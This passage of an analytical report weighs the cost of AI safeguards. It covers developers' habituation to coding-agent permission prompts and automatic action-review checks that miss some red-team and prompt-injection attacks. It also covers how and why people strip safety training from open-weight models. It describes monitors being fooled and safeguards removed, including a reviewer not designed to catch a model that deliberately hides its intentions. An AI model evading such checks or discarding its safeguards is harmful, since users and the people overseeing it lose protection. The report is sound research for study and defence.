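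*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with careful weighing. Of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny for six of seven types of action.

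Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who gave agents more freedom used more safeguards, which suggests that these developers were not relying on other protection. The answers describe what people remember doing, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that warning developers about incidents would make them read prompts.

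Records of code review show a similar decline in scrutiny over a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, approvals rose from 28% to 42% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human programmers' code fell over the same months. The records can't separate habit from earned trust, because they don't measure whether the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues favour habit, arguing that people who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But someone who has learned that the code is usually good has a sensible reason to inspect it less.

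### How much damage prompts must prevent

Herley's inequality compares the effort a precaution takes with the harm it prevents, and it applies to prompts with one addition, the share of dangerous actions that users catch. Prompts are worth answering if

n × t < c × D

where n is the number of prompts a day, t is the time each takes, c is the share of dangerous actions caught, and D is the damage those actions would do in a day if nobody stopped them.

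Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day at five seconds each, which takes 8.3 minutes. If she catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompts save more time than they take only if those actions would otherwise cause more than about 61 minutes of damage a day. Over 230 working days, that is 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks. An agent tidying up a hobby website is unlikely to do that much harm, but one with access to a company's customer database could do it with a single command, and much of the harm would fall on the customers.

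The next table changes the assumptions, using the times and catch rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

| Illustration | Prompts a day | Seconds each | Share caught | Damage needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 100 | 5 | 13.6% | 61 minutes |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 100 | 5 | 5% | 167 minutes |
| Conventional prompt, read with more care | 100 | 16.3 | 45% | 60 minutes |
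| Prompt that states the overall effect | 100 | 33.2 | 75.8% | 73 minutes |
| The same prompt, used seven times a day | 7 | 33.2 | 75.8% | 5 minutes |

Reading each prompt more carefully hardly changes the break-even point, because the extra time offsets the extra catches. Showing fewer prompts changes it a great deal, provided that the remaining prompts still cover the dangerous actions. The fourth row is optimistic because it assumes that people can maintain a 76% catch rate through 100 prompts a day, which nobody has shown.

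These calculations leave out the break in the developer's concentration and the time the agent sits idle if she is away when a prompt appears. Yan's participants also took about eight seconds per prompt, which would raise the total in the first row to about 97 minutes.

Permission prompts are much harder to justify once an automatic check is running. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six commands in 1,053 that the check had missed. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would be worthwhile only if the agent's actions risked more than 24 hours' worth of damage every day. Six commands are too few for a precise figure, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to justify asking about every action.

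### The automatic check becomes the default

In Anthropic's "auto mode", Claude Code carries out low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing the current project, without asking. A separate AI model compares the remaining actions with what the user requested and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude Code looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for permission.

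Auto mode began as an option in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Users who had already chosen another setting could keep it. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on the plans that changed in August for the computing used by auto mode's check, so the company pays that part of the alignment tax for them.

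Other companies have done the same. OpenAI added a similar reviewer to its coding agent, Codex, in April, and *Run Modes*, the guide to the rival coding tool Cursor, recommends automatic review for most people. Trębacz and colleagues say that manual approval had driven users to turn off all restrictions, write overly broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, a sandbox allowed 9,280 to run without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The automatic reviewer denied seven of them, and the agent found another way in four of those cases, leaving three interruptions.

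Anthropic also reports fewer interruptions. Claude Code works nine times longer between them in auto mode than under the old default, according to Vorwerck, who wrote the company's account of how customers use it. Business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may be because heavier users adopted it first, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software.

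The evidence on safety is less complete. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another outside test, commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the check, so the absence of successful attacks mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

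*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of the automatic check, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking users for approval, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

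### Where the trust has gone

Auto mode removes most of the burden on users' time, but they must trust a company's model to recognise danger. The company's incentives are the reverse of those that lead a security officer to write too many password rules. It gains when its agent runs longer without stopping, while much of the damage from a dangerous command that the model misses falls on users and outsiders. A public disaster would hurt the company's reputation, which gives it some reason for caution, but smaller losses may never become public.

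One tired developer may approve a bad command that another would refuse, but a mistake by a shared model can affect everyone who relies on it to check commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic changed its comparison between the two announcements. In March it wrote that the automatic check was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August it compared the check with the average user and found the check as good or better on every measure. Both statements can be true because they compare the check with different users. The average user's 13.6% is the wrong benchmark for a careful person working on something valuable, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

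Some of its customers already work this way. The Gusto engineer checks each action on live systems and says that "you're still responsible for what happens". An engineer at the robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own code but reads every review the agent writes for other teams before it goes out. The vendor selected these examples, but they match Herley's advice to spend effort in proportion to the risk.

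Willison's response is to look for ways to run agents where they can't reach anything they could harm. McGraw and Felten made the same argument for sandboxes in 1999. A sandbox limits the damage even when both the user and the automatic check misjudge a command. According to Anthropic, however, somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and it stops isolating the agent once the work requires network access.

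## Developers who remove safeguards from AI models

Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can publish the modified model for anyone to download, whereas turning off permission prompts affects one user's agent.

An open-weight model is a file of numbers. Safety training changes some of those numbers, and whoever holds the file can change them again. The company that made the model can't prevent this, because the altered copy runs on someone else's machine with no connection to the company. The company also can't update or recall copies that people have downloaded. Anyone running the model can also leave out the filters a provider would put around it.

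When a model runs on a provider's servers, users can only send it text and get text back. Some find wording that produces a harmful answer despite the model's safeguards, but they can't alter the model or delete its filters. The provider can also fix a weakness for everyone at once and close the accounts of people who exploit it.

### Counting altered models

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website that had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs searched the site for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. The firm found 17,727 candidates through keyword searches and the accounts of known producers. Among these, an AI model identified 3,471 altered models and 8,164 copies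 compressed to run on ordinary computers.

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The other 75% were ambiguous and could serve good or bad ends. No person checked the classifications, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often they were wrong.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a much larger number in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, finding 11,598 models without safeguards on a site with more than 700,000. They examined only 17,104 models, which they chose by searching for telltale words and popular model names. Many descriptions were incomplete, so they inferred which models lacked safeguards partly from the models and training data each was built on. They then ran a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all answered harmful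 requests.

The two counts are closer than they look, because Lin and colleagues include compressed copies in their total.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates covered | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Originals and blends of several models | 2,951 | 4,018 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Includes models that never had safeguards | Yes | No |

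The totals match closely partly by chance, since the studies cover different periods and count different things. A third study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), analysed 8,608 repositories and tested 20 altered models. According to 10a Labs, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the study's unsafe requests and altered ones with 74.1%. The original safeguards therefore missed some unsafe requests, and altering the models did not remove the safeguards completely.

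Altered models are a small share of the models on Hugging Face. theCUBE Research puts the number of public models there at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. The 12,182 altered models that 10a Labs counted by March are about 0.5% of public models, and the 3,471 originals are about 0.14%. The share among language models is higher because Hugging Face also hosts image and speech models.

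Their share of use is much harder to estimate. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all, but this total overstates demand for models whose safeguards have been removed. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are the original developers' own releases, not altered versions, and those seven account for about 40% of all the downloads. The most popular, with 20 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral.

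Downloads are also a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a person may download it once and use it for a year. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, still uses downloads as its main sign of adoption because they are public. The GitHub applications have an average of about seven stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks), which suggests that most are small projects.

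### What happened when removal became easy

Until late 2025, removing safeguards took a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then someone released a free program that made it far easier. 10a Labs found that developers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

This looks like a response to the work becoming easier. The program first appears in the data in November 2025, when it accounted for 132 new altered models, or 55.5% of that month's output. Other methods produced about 106, slightly more than the earlier monthly average, so the program seems to have added to the supply instead of replacing older methods. It also brought in new people, as the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055 and newcomers arrived about three times as fast as before. General growth of the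 site can't explain a jump of this size, since the number of public models rose by only about 3% a month in 2026.

However, developers were already making more models without safeguards before the program existed. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new ones, including copies, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The average of 89 probably understates how many originals developers were making just before November, and so exaggerates the jump.

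Developers created about 30 applications built on altered models a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before altered models became easy to make. 10a Labs links it to the spread of software that installs a compressed model with one command. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of altered models that this software offers by default. Developers apparently choose what is easy to install, though 10a Labs has no comparison with applications built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast.

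All this is good evidence that people remove safeguards more often when removal takes less effort. It is only weak evidence on whether they do so because they find the safeguards too burdensome, since easier removal could lead to more removals even if the safeguards had not been a nuisance. Nothing in the data suggests that models suddenly began refusing more harmless requests in November 2025.

A better test would compare models that refuse many harmless requests with equally popular models that refuse few. If the alignment tax leads developers to remove safeguards, they would alter the stricter models more often. Neither study made this comparison. 10a Labs thinks producers choose Alibaba's Qwen models mainly because the models are widely used, which would mean popularity matters more than strictness.

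### Why developers do it

Neither team asked developers why they removed safeguards, so the best evidence is the developers' own descriptions of their models. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for stated purposes and found that many models had several.

Over-refusal is the motive closest to Herley's account of security advice. Developers made 1,390 of the models, or 12%, for professional tasks such as programming, medicine and security testing, where ordinary models are more likely to refuse. A doctor whose question about lethal doses is refused has the same complaint as the biologists whom Anthropic's filters blocked. If an ordinary model could recognise her question as harmless, she would have no reason to look for an altered one. But 413 models offered help with offensive hacking, and the original developers intended some of the refusals these models avoid.

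Adult content is a more common purpose. Descriptions of 3,446 models mention sexual or otherwise explicit role-play, and 2,369 mention explicit stories. More accurate filters wouldn't satisfy these users, because a model that refuses to write erotica is usually following its developer's policy. The developer would have to allow the content, which it could do for fiction about adults, but it would still have to refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users, that reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse and later began removing them.

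Some developers object on principle to a company deciding what a program on their own computer may output, and would object even if the safeguard were perfectly accurate. The largest group in the study, 5,056 models, offers uncensored content in general. Its developers probably include both these objectors and people who were tired of false alarms.

Researchers have another reason to remove safeguards, which is to learn what a model could do without them. They need a model without safeguards for this even if the original rarely refuses harmless questions. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) says that much of the work on how models refuse aims to weaken refusal, though the paper itself uses related methods to strengthen it.

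Criminals want models without safeguards because working safeguards get in their way. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved such models, mostly advertisements for applications built on them. This is a small number, but criminals have little reason to advertise everything they use. Others have a commercial motive. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model and charges customers for access to it.

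A lower alignment tax would therefore remove only some of the demand. At most 56% of the models were made in response to over-refusal, and that assumes every model for professional tasks and every "general" one was. The true share is probably much lower. These percentages give extra weight to popular models, because each compressed copy counts separately.

The two studies give different estimates of how much of the use is malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub and judged most of them benign. They classified 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for explicit role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs' figure was 25%. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted as malicious, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how much of the use is criminal.

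### Safety lost by accident

Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models, training them further on their own examples to do a particular job better. Even harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Accidental weakening could affect more people than deliberate removal does, since fine-tuned versions account for 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

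In recent studies, fine-tuning weakens models' safeguards modestly on average. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on medical, legal and financial questions. One model already answered every harmful request before fine-tuning. For the other two, the share of harmful requests they didn't refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst case.

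An earlier version of the paper reported a collapse in refusals, with one model failing to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" but didn't recognise curly apostrophes, so it counted many refusals as compliance. The corrected figure was 10%, compared with 8.5% before the training.

Han and Takahashi tested fine-tuned models that other people had published. In one family, the models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. These eight models include a base model that had not yet had safety training, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. One model scored 6.2 points higher than the original, and a second family had no average loss.

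Their sample also shows how hard it is to tell from test scores whether a model's safeguards were weakened deliberately or by accident. A model that someone had deliberately altered to stop it refusing requests lost 1.9 points, while one trained to write code lost 3.1. A buyer who saw only the scores would have suspected the coding model of deliberate tampering, though both models are very small and the difference is too slight to mean much.

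The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety can depend on which test a deployer uses. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on harmless tasks. After training on school maths, one model gave fewer harmful answers than before on one set of questions and more on another. Models trained on multiple-choice tests sometimes answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and an automatic grader labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

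Medical training also has mixed effects on model safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medically trained models was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three others were less safe. A hospital therefore can't assume that fine-tuning either preserved or removed the original model's safeguards.

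Preserving safeguards can also make a model less accurate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested a method for protecting safeguards during fine-tuning. On science questions, the safest version of one small model gave harmful answers 6.0% of the time instead of 10.8%, but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. The company deploying the model would notice the lost accuracy in its own tests, while the harmful answers might hurt someone else. The same method made another model both safer and better at maths, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

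Accidental loss of safeguards therefore needs a different response from deliberate removal. A deployer who weakened a model by accident has reason to welcome a good test or an easy repair, but someone who removed the safeguards on purpose already knows what the test would find.

### Filters that deployers can turn down

Companies that rent a model from a provider can't change its weights, but they often control some of the filters around it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several examples. Google's cloud service lets customers adjust filters for four kinds of content, including harassment and dangerous material. OpenAI offers a free service that checks text and images, but developers have to build it into their applications. OpenAI also recommends precautions such as human review, but its platform doesn't enforce them.

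No published figures appear to show how many deployers keep these filters, loosen them or never switch them on. Providers could probably supply some, since a company that runs a configurable filter can see each customer's setting. Those figures would need context, because a hospital might loosen a filter that blocks questions about injuries, and a company that never calls OpenAI's checking service may use another one.

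The closest evidence is about people who run models themselves. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running open models outside the safeguards and monitoring that providers supply by default. Nearly half could do more than produce text, such as run code. But the scan doesn't show how many of the computers ran altered models, or how many owners had added their own filters. Many owners may not have realised that strangers could reach their computers.

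### A sensible choice with other people's losses

Suppose false refusals waste ten hours of a developer's time a year, and removing the safeguards takes her one hour. At Herley's figure of $14.50 an hour, she gains about $130. If she uses the altered model only for honest work, her choice affects hardly anyone else and resembles a user's decision to skip a tiresome password rule.

If the developer publishes her modified model, Herley's calculation has to include everyone who downloads it. Suppose 10,000 people do and each honest user saves $20, or about $200,000 in total. Those savings would be outweighed if one criminal used the model to do $1 million of damage that he couldn't have done with the original. The developer would still be $130 better off. As with the owners of hijacked cameras, her own gains and losses are a poor guide to whether her choice is good for society.

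These figures are invented, and no one knows the important one, which is how much harm an altered model adds beyond what criminals could have done with the original or with the thousands of altered models already available. Another altered copy of an old model probably adds very little, but the first altered copy of a much more capable model could add a great deal. Whoever publishes that first copy has no more reason to consider the victims than the developer in the example.

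Taking down a model seldom makes it unavailable, because other accounts repackage each original 2.4 times on average. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the models they identified had spread to other sites. Hosting sites can still have some effect, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Acting against those accounts wouldn't stop a determined criminal, who needs only one copy, but it would make altered models less convenient, and the applications suggest that convenience matters.

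Easier security advice helps each person who starts to follow it, even if her neighbours don't. Altered models are closer to Varian's weakest-link case. If safeguards became so accurate that nine in ten of the 1,055 producers lost interest in removing them, about 100 producers would remain, and any one of them could publish a model for everyone else to download.
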